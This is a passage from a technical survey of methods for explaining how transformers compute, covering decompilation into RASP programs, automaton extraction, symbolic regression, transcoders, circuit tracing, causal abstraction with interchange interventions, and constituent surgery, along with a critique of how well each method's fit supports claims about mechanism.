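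To shorten the program, the method puts a trainable gate on each connection. Training balances closeness to the original outputs against the number of open connections, and a learned constant replaces each closed one. Pruning starts with connections between whole components and then moves to single terms, which avoids writing out the 16 million lines. Where possible, the method then replaces the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "select the positions where the key equals the query". A program counts as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the transformer's prediction at every scored position.

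Both programs for finding the most frequent character reduce to the same three lines. These lines average all tokens to get each character's share of the string, then use the shares as scores, so the most frequent character scores highest.

Copying a list without repeated items takes two rounds of attention. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the transformer has just written 14. In the first round, each position stores the token before it, so the position of 23 in the original list stores 14. In the second, the current position attends to the position that stores 14, and the transformer writes that position's own token, 23. This is an induction head, a pattern that other researchers had already found in language models, but here the procedure recovered it automatically. The algorithm depends on the items being unique, because if 14 occurred twice, two positions would match in the second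 round.

### Which transformers have a short program

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept at least the model that performed best on the longer inputs. According to an earlier conjecture, transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task, so these models were the most likely to contain such a program.

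| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (sorting, copying, counting and so on) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method extracted a program for 17 of the 28 tasks. Among the models that generalised, all five failures came from the normalisation step. One of these failures was on brackets nested at most three deep, although the method worked for limits of two, four and twelve. Since these languages are so similar, the failure must come from how that particular network solved the task.

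Whether a model generalises is strongly but not perfectly linked to whether it can be decompiled. Huang and colleagues retrained one architecture per algorithmic task from ten random starting points. Of the 80 resulting models, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but the two groups were not identical. On one task, two models could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised, and on another, all ten generalised but three could not be decompiled.

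The test is also hard to pass for models that don't generalise, because the program has to match their erratic behaviour on long inputs. Huang and colleagues took six such models that were nearly perfect at the training lengths and required the program to match them only at those lengths. Three became decompilable, and the other three still failed almost completely. Some transformers apparently solve a task well without following any short program of this kind.

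Different networks often lead to the same program, which is a good sign because it means one program can describe an algorithm that several networks share. The ten models retrained on the most-frequent-character task had seven different patterns of surviving connections, but they all led to the same program because the program doesn't specify which head or layer carries out each step.

The programs are less readable than ordinary code, though. Library operations replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLPs. The rest are still learned tables and functions that a person has to interpret. For example, Huang and colleagues inferred from twelve sample inputs that one unnamed function in the sorting program turns a mixture of candidate numbers into a single choice. Their interpretation is plausible, but the 90% score does not test it, because the program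 runs the learned function and not their description of it.

### Extracting an automaton

An earlier attempt used a simpler kind of program, a finite automaton, which reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. A standard algorithm called L* can learn an automaton from queries about whether the system under study accepts a given string and whether the current guess is equivalent to that system.

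Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, applied L* to BERT-style transformers that they had trained to recognise formal languages. These transformers process all symbols at once, so they have no state that changes with each symbol. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a recurrent network to reproduce the transformer's answers and to produce, at the end of each string, a vector close to the transformer's CLS vector. They then ran L* on the recurrent network, so the automaton is two distillation steps removed from the transformer.

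On the 11 languages that the transformer had learned, the automaton agreed with it on 95% to 100% of strings. On the five it had not learned, agreement ranged from 69% to 99.6%. The 99.6% is suspicious because it comes from parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s is even, where the transformer was right only half the time. The automaton was extracted from a recurrent network that agreed with the transformer on only 49.9% of parity strings, so it could not have scored 99.6% by copying that network. The transformer and the automaton may both have given the same answer to nearly every string, in which case the high score means very little.

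For two languages that the transformer had learned imperfectly or not at all, the automata had about 30 states, although fewer than 10 would be enough for either language. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer memorises sequences instead of finding the rule. The extra states could also have come from the recurrent network or from L*. Zhang and colleagues describe the transitions between states as a "simulation" of how a transformer understands a language.

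The two methods gave different results on the language of binary strings without three 0s in a row. The automaton matched its transformer perfectly, but Huang and colleagues could not decompile their transformer, even though it made no mistakes. The transformers were different, and the methods also require different things of the surrogate. A D-RASP program has to work as part of the transformer's own computation, while an automaton only has to give the right answers, so some automaton will fit any transformer that recognises this language, however that transformer computes.

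### Formulas for single layers

In language models, researchers have so far replaced only parts of the network. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. The search keeps a population of formulas, changes and recombines them at random, and favours those that are accurate and simple.

When they applied it to the answers of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the chosen formula for multiplying two three-digit numbers was

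$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

This formula is the correct product plus a usually small correction. Tan and colleagues interpret such extra terms as the model's systematic errors. But the formula was fitted only to answers, so it isn't evidence that the model computes a sine.

Tan and colleagues replaced MLP layers inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with formulas found by symbolic regression. Each MLP has far too many inputs for this method, so they first used principal component analysis to compress its input to 32 numbers and its output to 8. They then searched for eight formulas, one per output number. They did this separately for all 28 layers and began by replacing the layers where the formulas did the least harm.

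They measured the harm in perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, which rises as predictions get worse. Replacing one layer raised perplexity by 0.444. Replacing four raised it by up to 3 points, equivalent to about 10% more cross-entropy, and made the model 9.8% faster. These figures are close to a best case because they chose the layers that were easiest to replace.

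To find out how much of the damage came from compression, Tan and colleagues ran a control that kept the original MLP but compressed its input and output in the same way. They report in their summary that the two versions did nearly the same damage in most settings, and conclude that compression is the limiting factor. Their detailed results differ somewhat from this summary, with the formulas doing better than the compressed MLP, especially when several layers are replaced. In either case, the formulas themselves add little or no loss.

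The formulas beat the original layer under the same conditions, so they are probably not a faithful copy of it. The MLP never received compressed inputs in training, whereas the search fitted the formulas to predict the output as well as possible from those 32 numbers. If this explains the result, the formulas describe how to predict the output from a summary of the input, which may differ from the function the layer computes. The difference doesn't matter for speeding up a model, which was the purpose of the experiment.

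Tan and colleagues had more success at recovering known laws from networks designed to compute separate functions in separate components. In a network that models moving particles, for instance, one component has to compute the force between each pair, and the search recovered the correct force laws from it. A transformer's MLP isn't designed to compute a particular function, and a single function may be spread over several layers.

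### Transcoders and explanations in words

Individual neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a wider replacement layer that avoids some of this. It learns to predict the MLP's output from its input while keeping all but a few of its units, called features, at zero. The version that Paulo and Belrose trained is

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

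TopK keeps the 32 largest of 32,768 feature values and sets the others to zero. The skip term adds a linear function of the input, which improved the fit.

They used it to replace one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small language model. This alone made the model's predictions about as poor as those of an earlier checkpoint trained on only 25% of the text.

Paulo and Belrose then tested whether descriptions could replace the features. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature, based on passages where the feature was active. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, read the explanation and a new passage and estimated, on a scale from zero to ten, how active the feature should be. Paulo and Belrose corrected these estimates for Llama's tendency to overestimate, then substituted them for the real feature values. The transcoder's second half turned them into the layer's output.

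The result was hardly better than setting the layer's output to zero. Performance fell to that of a copy trained on 10% to 15% of the text.

Only 32 features should be active at a time, but even estimates that were right for 99% of the inactive features would switch on more than 300 by mistake. The actual estimates were right for about 80%, which means over 6,000 mistakes. The correction removed many of these but also switched off features that should have been active.

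Paulo and Belrose mainly blame the explanations for not being specific enough about when a feature is inactive. Llama may also have misapplied some good explanations. Either way, the experiment shows the value of running an explanation, since a description such as "plural nouns" can look right in a list of examples and still be far too vague to replace the feature.

### Replacing every MLP at once

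The largest experiment of this kind comes from the AI company Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^{k}$ for the feature values at layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP at layer $l$ is

$$\hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W^{k\to l} a^{k}$$

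The training loss is the sum of the squared errors across all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The transcoder must therefore match the transformer at every layer, not just at the end.

Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. For an 18-layer transformer, the version with the most features (10 million) chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. To exclude easy tokens, the test used only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors build up because each layer works from the imperfect outputs of earlier layers.

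To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer copy of the transformer. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the main step as adding the reconstruction error back to the transcoder's prediction at each layer. This error is $e^l = y^l - \hat y^{\,l}$, where $y^l$ is the MLP's real output on that prompt and $\hat y^{\,l}$ is the transcoder's prediction. The copy also freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation at their original values. With these changes, it reproduces the transformer's output on that prompt exactly.

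This exact match is not evidence for the features, because the error terms would guarantee it for any transcoder. Suppose an MLP squares its input, so that 3 gives 9. One replacement computes $2x$, which gives 6 and needs an error term of 3. Another computes $6x$, which gives 18 and needs an error term of −9. With these corrections, both return 9. If the input rises to 4 and the error terms stay fixed, the MLP returns 16, the first replacement 11 and the second 15. The first replacement is less accurate at 4, even though it needed the smaller correction at 3.

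Ameisen and colleagues recognise the problem and define "mechanistic faithfulness" as the extent to which the copy and the transformer respond the same way to changes in their internal states. They pushed the transformer's vectors in the direction of a feature and checked whether later features and the output changed as the copy predicted. Across prompts, the changes were generally of the predicted kind, with some deviations. This supports the main steps in their diagrams, though it is a looser standard than requiring the changes to match the predicted size.

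Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The diagram shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features for writing that word's first letter to features for writing "DAG". "National" seems to have almost no influence. They suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the diagram cannot show because the copy reuses the original model's attention patterns rather than computing its own.

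### Fidelity against the strength of the hypothesis

Giving any of these surrogates more freedom lets it match the transformer more closely, but makes a match weaker evidence of how the transformer works. The table shows what each surrogate had to match.

| Surrogate | Target of the fit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton | the transformer's answers and final CLS vector, by way of a recurrent network | same answer on 69% to 100% of strings |
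| D-RASP program | the transformer's outputs, starting from its own weights | match on at least 90% of inputs for 17 of 28 tasks |
| Layer formulas | the compressed output of each replaced MLP | perplexity up by 0.444 for one layer |
| Explanations in words | the value of each feature in one layer | little better than deleting the layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the output of every MLP | same next token in 50% of selected cases |
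| Copy with error terms | the output of every MLP on one prompt | exact match by construction |

The copy with error terms matches the original model perfectly, but it would do so whatever its features were. The explanations in words contain 32,768 specific claims about when features are active, and the model barely works when it runs on them. The cross-layer transcoder lies between these two extremes. It rests on the claim that a limited number of features, active a few at a time, can replace the MLPs, but this is a fairly weak restriction because there are millions of features to choose from.

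Matching each layer is a harder test than matching final outputs, because a surrogate can't cancel an error in one layer with another error later on. But it doesn't establish how each layer computes its output, as the compressed formulas show. D-RASP's score compares only outputs, but most of its program comes from the transformer's own weights, so a good score is stronger evidence about the mechanism than it would be for an automaton. The deletions are also interventions. However, the constants, the rescaling and some of the MLPs are trained to preserve the outputs, as in ordinary distillation.

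The trade-off between program length and agreement is more severe for some transformers than others, so it can serve as evidence about how they work. Huang and colleagues plot it for each model. The full translation agrees almost perfectly with the transformer but is just the transformer in another notation. If agreement collapses as soon as lines are removed, the method cannot find a short program that matches the transformer. When a program shrinks from 16 million lines to three and agreement stays above 90%, the result would be hard to explain unless the transformer worked in roughly the same way as the short program.

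So far this has happened only in small transformers, each trained on one task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, because its training text is so varied. They think it may contain short programs for particular tasks, as the induction heads found in language models suggest, but they have not yet tested this.

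## The view that only interventions show a structure is causal

Almost every score so far compares a surrogate with a transformer that runs without intervention. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their co-workers at Stanford hold that no such score can establish a causal claim. They instead change a state inside the network and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

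On this view, saying that a teacher uses a vector for "old dogs" means that changing that vector while everything else stays the same would change the output in a particular way. Runs without interventions never provide this comparison, because the vector changes only when the words change, and then every other state that depends on those words changes too. Collecting more sentences doesn't help, because in each one the input determines all the internal states.

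Scientists who study economies or brains often have to accept this limit. But *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a neural network is a closed system in which the experimenter can observe and set every state. On this view, researchers have little excuse for settling for a good fit when they can run the decisive experiment.

### Right answers from the wrong structure

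*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a tiny example of a network whose outputs match a hypothesis perfectly although its internal states do not. The network computes whether two inputs are both true. It adds the values of its two internal units, subtracts 1, and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Sum minus 1 | Answer |
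|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

The obvious hypothesis is that the first unit stores the first input and the second unit stores the second. A student built this way would reproduce all four answers. An intervention can test the hypothesis by running the network on (false, true) while replacing the first unit's value with its value from (true, false). If the hypothesis is right, both units now store "true" and the network should answer "true". The actual sum is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network answers "false".

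Six of the 32 such swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each unit) fail, which gives a score of 81.25%. They fail because each unit also carries a trace of the other input. When both inputs are true, the two traces, 0.05 each, raise the sum from 0.95 to 1.05, so the network depends on information that the hypothesis leaves out.

The hypothesis was about what each unit stores, and the only way to test that is to change one unit without the other. The network's response to the combination of 0.45 and 0.50 is therefore relevant, even though no real input produces that combination. Its absence from real inputs does limit the result, since the failed swap doesn't reveal any mistake the network would make in use.

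### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of a network if each of its variables corresponds to a separate set of neurons, and changing a variable always has the same effect as changing its neurons. Geiger and colleagues (2021) explain how to test for this, using the example of a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$.

1. *State the hypothesis as a causal model.* The model first computes $S_1 = x + y$ and then outputs $S_1 + z$.
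2. *Choose an alignment.* The researcher guesses that a particular vector in the network, at location $L_1$, stores $S_1$.
3. *Swap and compare.* The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then repeats the base run with the vector at $L_1$ taken from the source run. This is an *interchange intervention*.

The network normally returns 6 for the base (1, 2, 3). In the causal model, swapping in the value from the source (4, 5, 6) sets $S_1$ to 4 + 5 = 9, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. Other answers would indicate what is wrong with the hypothesis. The network would still return 6 if it didn't use $L_1$, 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if $L_1$ stored only $x$, and 15 if $L_1$ stored the complete sum.

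The hypothesis passes if causal model $C$ and network $N$ agree for every base $a$ and source $a'$:

$$C^{S_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

The vector at $L_1$ may also contain information about $z$ that a probe could detect, but the equation can still hold if this information does not affect the output. A causal abstraction can therefore be much simpler than the network it describes. In real networks, the equation rarely holds for every pair, so researchers usually report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree.

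### Phrase relations in BERT

The 2021 study's main experiment used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were artificial and full of quantifiers and negation. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct label can be calculated in a tree structure by comparing matching words, then the phrases they form, and finally the whole sentences.

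The training set contained only as many examples as a simple symbolic model would need to work out all the rules. BERT reached 88.50% on the test set. A bidirectional recurrent network reached 46.32%, even though it learned 99.42% of the training examples. BERT even beat a network with the correct tree built into its architecture, which reached 80.21%. Accuracy alone can't show that BERT learned something like the tree, though these results suggest it.

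Geiger and colleagues therefore tested one phrase at a time. Suppose the base pair is "some baker sells some old bread" and "some baker sells some bread". The first sentence entails the second because old bread is a kind of bread. If the source pair has the broader object in its first sentence, such as "chair" followed by "red chair", inserting that relation into the base should change the label from entailment to neutral. They checked whether some vector in BERT stores the relation between the two objects and produces this change when swapped.

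For each phrase and each candidate location, they tried all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. Since no location passed every test, they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap succeeded in both directions. These groups were large in BERT for nearly every phrase, and much smaller in the recurrent network. For the object noun phrase, the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. Probes, by contrast, could recover the relation between the objects from nearly every location tested.

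The contrast with probes is the most convincing part of the study. The groups are harder to interpret, because a group qualified if just one of its swaps was supposed to change the answer. A location with no influence on the output would pass all the swaps that are supposed to change nothing. The training also covered the relations between matching phrases, not only between whole sentences, which may have encouraged BERT to compute them. Because each phrase had its own test, the results don't show that BERT combines the relations in the order set by the tree.

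### Checking a transformer against a program

Swapping a whole vector is a crude test if the vector stores several things at once. A later method from the same group, *distributed alignment search*, swaps only part of it. The method learns a rotation of the vector space and exchanges the values along the first few rotated axes. With $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and source vectors, and $R$ for the matrix whose columns are those axes, the new vector is

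$$\tilde h = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$$

For example, let the base be (3, 1), the source (1, 5), and the only axis (0.6, 0.8). The base has the value 2.6 along this axis, and the source has 4.6. The swap moves the base by the difference, 2, along the axis to (4.2, 2.6). The value along the perpendicular axis stays at 1.8. The search adjusts the rotation to make as many swaps as possible succeed, without changing the network's parameters.

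*Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) used this method to check a transformer against a program that theorists had written in advance. The program adds 1 to a binary number and is written in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. For each output bit, it retrieves the input bit at the same position, sets a carry to 1 if all the lower bits are 1, and flips the retrieved bit if the carry is 1. In 0011, for example, the second bit from the left is 0 and both bits to its right are 1, so the carry is 1 and the output bit is 1. The complete answer is 0100.

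Each step of the program becomes a variable in a causal model. Lu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on examples of the task without instructing it to follow the program. They then searched for each variable after every attention and MLP step. The table shows accuracies for 16-bit numbers, where chance is 0.5.

| Location | Retrieved bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
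| First MLP | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Second attention layer | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Second MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Each variable scored highest where one would expect from the program. The best scores stayed at 0.95 or above for numbers up to 24 bits. A linear probe could read all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping along the probe's direction succeeded only 68% to 82% of the time.

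The controls are unusually thorough. In an untrained transformer, the same search scored no better than chance. When Lu and colleagues replaced the final step of the program with a different logical operation, the score for the output bit fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. They also tested the program on a transformer trained to subtract 1. The variable for the retrieved bit, which is part of both tasks, still scored 0.97, while the other two variables fell to chance.

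The order in which the variables appeared during training also fits the program. The transformer had memorised its training examples by step 1,800 but did not generalise until about step 18,600. Shortly before it generalised, the accuracies rose first for the retrieved bit, then for the carry and last for the output.

The output bit's score is the least informative of the three, though, because that bit is the network's answer, and almost any accurate network would pass a swap of it near the last layer. The evidence for the program comes from the retrieved bit and the carry. Even for these two variables, Lu and colleagues used only pairs in which the variable differed between base and source, so the correct prediction was always that the output bit would flip. They did not check that a swap between inputs with the same value leaves the answer unchanged.

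### Constituent surgery

Supporters of distillation can accept the demand for interventions and use the student to carry them out. A fitted TPR specifies what each filler-role pair contributes to the teacher's vector $h$, so it also specifies how to replace one pair with another:

$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{dogs}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}}) + W(f_{\text{cats}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}})$$

The rest of the teacher then runs on $h'$. If it behaves as though the sentence had been about cats, it relies on this part of the structure.

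Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced this procedure, called constituent surgery, and applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN commands. The best role scheme they wrote by hand had a substitution score of only 44%, so they trained a student that learned its own role scheme from a set of 50 roles, and it scored 94.83%. The learned roles were interpretable. For instance, one occurred only with the word "and", and another always marked the last word before "after".

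Soulos and colleagues turned "jump opposite left" into "jump around left" by subtracting the pair for "opposite" from the network's vector and adding the pair for "around". The output correctly changed from two left turns and a jump to a repeated sequence of turning and jumping. They also edited "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" five times in a row, changing both verbs, a direction, a number and finally "opposite". The network gave the correct output after every edit. They report high accuracy for long series of such edits.

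McCoy and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-OSS-20b on the six tasks from their substitution test. According to their best role scheme, each token's vector also represents all earlier tokens. Changing "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet." therefore requires a separate edit at "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the period, in every layer. Average accuracy across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, was 0.903.

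| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

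Most of these figures are well above the average, so some other kinds of edit must have worked noticeably less well. McCoy and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a sign that the model is only approximately symbolic. The model's ordinary errors, especially on syllogisms, could also explain part of it.

The arithmetic edits also provide evidence about whether the model stores the product of two numbers separately, which the substitution test left open. In one example, the input was −2 + 3 × −4, and changing 3 to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. The edit has no term to update a stored product of −12, so a model that relied on one would often have given the wrong answer. Since 97.8% of these edits succeeded, the model either doesn't depend on a stored product or recomputes it from the edited numbers.

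McCoy and colleagues then repeated the edits on only the token concerned, without changing the later tokens. Changing a filler worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much less well. This suggests that a word's identity is stored mostly at its own token, while information about its place in the structure is spread over several tokens.

This weakens the evidence from the filler edits. Changing "spy" to "astronaut" at its own token in every layer is close to giving the model a different word, and any competent model should respond to that. The role edits are better evidence, because the word stays where it is in the input while the model behaves as though it were elsewhere. These edits also can't work by altering a built-in position vector, because GPT-OSS handles position inside the attention calculation instead of adding such vectors to its representations. In a further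 check, edits that followed sentence structure succeeded, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

A good fit followed by successful constituent surgery is, in one respect, stronger evidence that a structure is causal than a high score from distributed alignment search alone. The search learns its rotation by trying swaps and keeping what works, so a high score partly reflects that training. In constituent surgery, the formula is fitted only to the teacher's undisturbed vectors, so the edits could have failed even if the fit was good.

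### Why surgery does not reveal the steps

Surgery supports the claim that the teacher relies on a structure, but gives less support to the claim that it builds the structure step by step. The flat teacher from the averaging example shows why, because it never forms a vector for "old dogs".

In "old dogs bark", replace dogs = (0, 4) with cats = (0, 8). In the tree-shaped teacher, the phrase vector changes from (2, 2) to (2, 4), and the sentence vector from (3, 3) to

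$$\tfrac{(2,4) + (4,4)}{2} = (3,4)$$

In the flat teacher, the new sentence vector is

$$\tfrac14(4,0) + \tfrac14(0,8) + \tfrac12(4,4) = (3,4)$$

Surgery on the sentence vector subtracts ¼(0, 4) and adds ¼(0, 8), which also turns (3, 3) into (3, 4). It works equally well for both teachers, and any network that reads the edited vector will produce the output it would for "old cats bark". This is evidence of reliance, but the result is the same whether or not the teacher built the phrase.

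One has to intervene at the phrase to tell the two apart. In the tree-shaped teacher, the experimenter can replace the vector (2, 2) in a run on "old dogs bark" with (2, 4) from a run on "old cats bark", and get (3, 4). The flat teacher has no phrase vector to replace.

This test works only if the experimenter requires a single vector to represent the phrase. Causal abstraction allows a variable to correspond to any set of neurons, so the experimenter could instead treat the two weighted word vectors for "old" and "dogs" together as the phrase. Swapping both at once gives (3, 4) in the flat teacher too. Swapping "dogs" and "bark" together works just as well, although they don't form a phrase in the correct tree. A successful swap of a phrase is therefore weak evidence about grouping unless swaps fail for groups of words that aren't phrases.

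The edits to GPT-OSS don't settle the question either. They reach the model's intermediate layers, but they change the contributions of individual words, and the formula has no phrase vectors to swap.

### Training the student on interventions

Another response is to include interventions in the student's training. The 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives the basic method, although in that paper the network learns to imitate a causal model. Training makes the same swap in both and penalises the network if its output differs from the causal model's. If the penalty reaches zero for all swaps, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. For the two-unit network above, a single training step raised the swap score from 81.25% to 100% without changing any of its four ordinary answers.

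On three larger tasks, involving images, navigation commands and language inference, this training improved both generalisation and agreement with the causal model more than the alternatives tested. But the training can't show how an existing teacher works, because it produces a different network.

*Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2022), by Wu, Geiger and others, applies the idea to distillation. Here the teacher stays fixed and the student learns from its responses to swaps. With $T$ for the teacher, $S$ for the student, and $L$ and $V$ for the states that the researcher has aligned in each, the additional loss has the form

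$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(T^{L \leftarrow s}(b),\; S^{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where $b$ and $s$ are the base and source inputs. Wu and colleagues added this loss to the usual ones when compressing BERT. The resulting students predicted missing words better than ordinarily distilled ones and did better on several standard language tasks. Their students were smaller transformers, so the experiment doesn't test a theory of grammar.

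But the loss would suit a structured student. In Pandey's design, $V$ could be the student's vector for "old dogs" and $L$ a candidate location in the teacher. Training would then favour a student whose phrase vectors have the same effects as something inside the teacher, rather than any student that produces the right sentence vector. If this worked for the correct trees and failed for random ones, it would be much better evidence of mechanism than a fit to final embeddings.

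*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2023) changes the teacher's input instead of its internal states. A proxy model learns to match the teacher's outputs on real texts. It also learns internal representations that a researcher can edit to predict what the teacher would do if the text were different, for example if a restaurant review criticised the service instead of praising it. It learns these representations from texts that people have rewritten or from existing texts that differ in roughly the right way. The best proxies performed about as well as their teachers, so they could replace them.

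The objection that a student has been tested only on unchanged inputs does not apply to such a proxy. It can show how a concept in the text causally affects the teacher's answer. But all the internal edits are made to the proxy, and the teacher might compute the same responses by other steps, so the evidence concerns the teacher's behaviour rather than its representations.

### When the alignment does the computing

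The intervention school also has a weakness, because every swap depends on a map between the variables of the hypothesis and the states of the network. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any function, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment, they aligned randomly initialized language models to an algorithm for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name. The swaps succeeded 100% of the time, even though the models couldn't do the task.

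Suppose, for example, that a network computes whether three bits $x$, $y$ and $z$ contain an odd number of 1s, and the hypothesis is that it first computes whether $x$ and $y$ differ. Suppose also that one layer only stores the three bits. A non-linear map can convert them into three other values: whether $x$ and $y$ differ, $y$ itself, and $z$ itself. The map loses no information, so it can be reversed.

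Let the base be (0, 0, 1) and the source (1, 0, 0). The experimenter rewrites both with the map, copies from the source to the base the fact that $x$ and $y$ differ, and reverses the map. The result is (1, 0, 1), which the network correctly classifies as having an even number of 1s. This works for every pair of inputs, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score at a layer where the network has not yet compared anything, because the map made the comparison. Andreas's proof that tree reconstruction error is always zero with an unrestricted composition function shows the same weakness in structured students.

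The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations of distributed alignment search. This is reasonable because later layers begin by applying linear operations to a vector, so they can easily use a variable that is stored linearly. Lu and colleagues' results show that the restriction has some effect. The carry is a non-linear function of several bits, and their search found it only after the MLP that could compute it (0.96), not after the first attention layer (0.53). Their search also stayed at chance on an untrained transformer, whereas Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps succeeded on untrained models.

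Sutter and colleagues respond that linearity is a further assumption about how networks store information, not part of the definition of causal abstraction. The causal conclusion is only as secure as that assumption, which doesn't always hold. In the list-reversing network that Zhang and McCoy studied, linear probes often failed to identify the first item even though the network used it reliably. A linear search could miss a variable of this kind, but a more flexible search might find one that the network doesn't have.

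Testing the map on new inputs can reveal that it has memorised the training pairs, but not that it has learned the algorithm itself, because then it will succeed on new inputs too. It is better to run the same search on an untrained network and with a wrong hypothesis, as Lu and colleagues did, and to discount any map that also succeeds there. This is less of a problem for constituent surgery, because its formula is restricted and its training never rewards successful edits.

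Even linear maps give little protection against misleading successes when the hypothesis consists of linear steps. In the addition example, a layer might store only the numbers (1, 2, 3). A rotation can pick out the axis along which $x + y$ varies, and swapping in the value from (4, 5, 6) changes the stored numbers to (4, 5, 3). The network then returns 12, as predicted, although it had not yet added anything at that layer. Pandey's hypothesis is open to the same problem because he concluded that much of the composition in sentence embeddings is linear. If he is right, a search could find a "phrase vector" in layers where the teacher has only stored the separate words. A successful swap would be evidence that the teacher builds phrases only if swaps failed in those earlier layers and for groups of words that are not phrases.

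## Does a good fit come from the teacher or from the student?

Sutter and colleagues could match untrained language models to an algorithm because their alignment maps were flexible enough to do the computation themselves. Structured students raise a similar doubt because they also have adjustable parameters, and a parser often gives them information that the teacher may not represent. Some students are too restricted by their fixed architecture to fit just any teacher, as defenders of distillation argue, but others are not. Researchers can test how restricted a student is by training control students the same way, but with a wrong, random or absent structure.

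### Spare capacity

A student with enough spare capacity can store each case separately, without using the regularities that its architecture is meant to express. For a TPR, this becomes possible when the filler and role vectors are long enough. Let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). The tables for cats-subject, cats-object, dogs-subject and dogs-object are then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

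Each pair has its own cell, and the matrix $W$ has a separate column for each cell, so $W$ can give the four pairs any four vectors. The vectors for "cats" as subject and "cats" as object then need not have anything in common. The formula still adds up its pairs, but it acts as a lookup table for whole pairs.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this loophole, and their letter experiments come close to it: each filler and role vector had 20 numbers, nearly as many as there were letters (26) and bidirectional roles (21). However, these students could not have memorised whole lists. By my count they had about 27,000 parameters, most of them in $W$, and had to match 50,000 training vectors of 64 numbers each, or about 120 target numbers per parameter. Pandey's experiment, by contrast, had roughly 280 parameters per target number.

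### Structure that comes from a parser

SynNaMoN gets its trees from a treebank, and the GPT-OSS students get their roles from hand-written parsers. If the score counts correct answers, information from a parser can raise it above what the teacher's vectors alone would support. This may be why a decoder did better on the formula's vectors than on the real ones.

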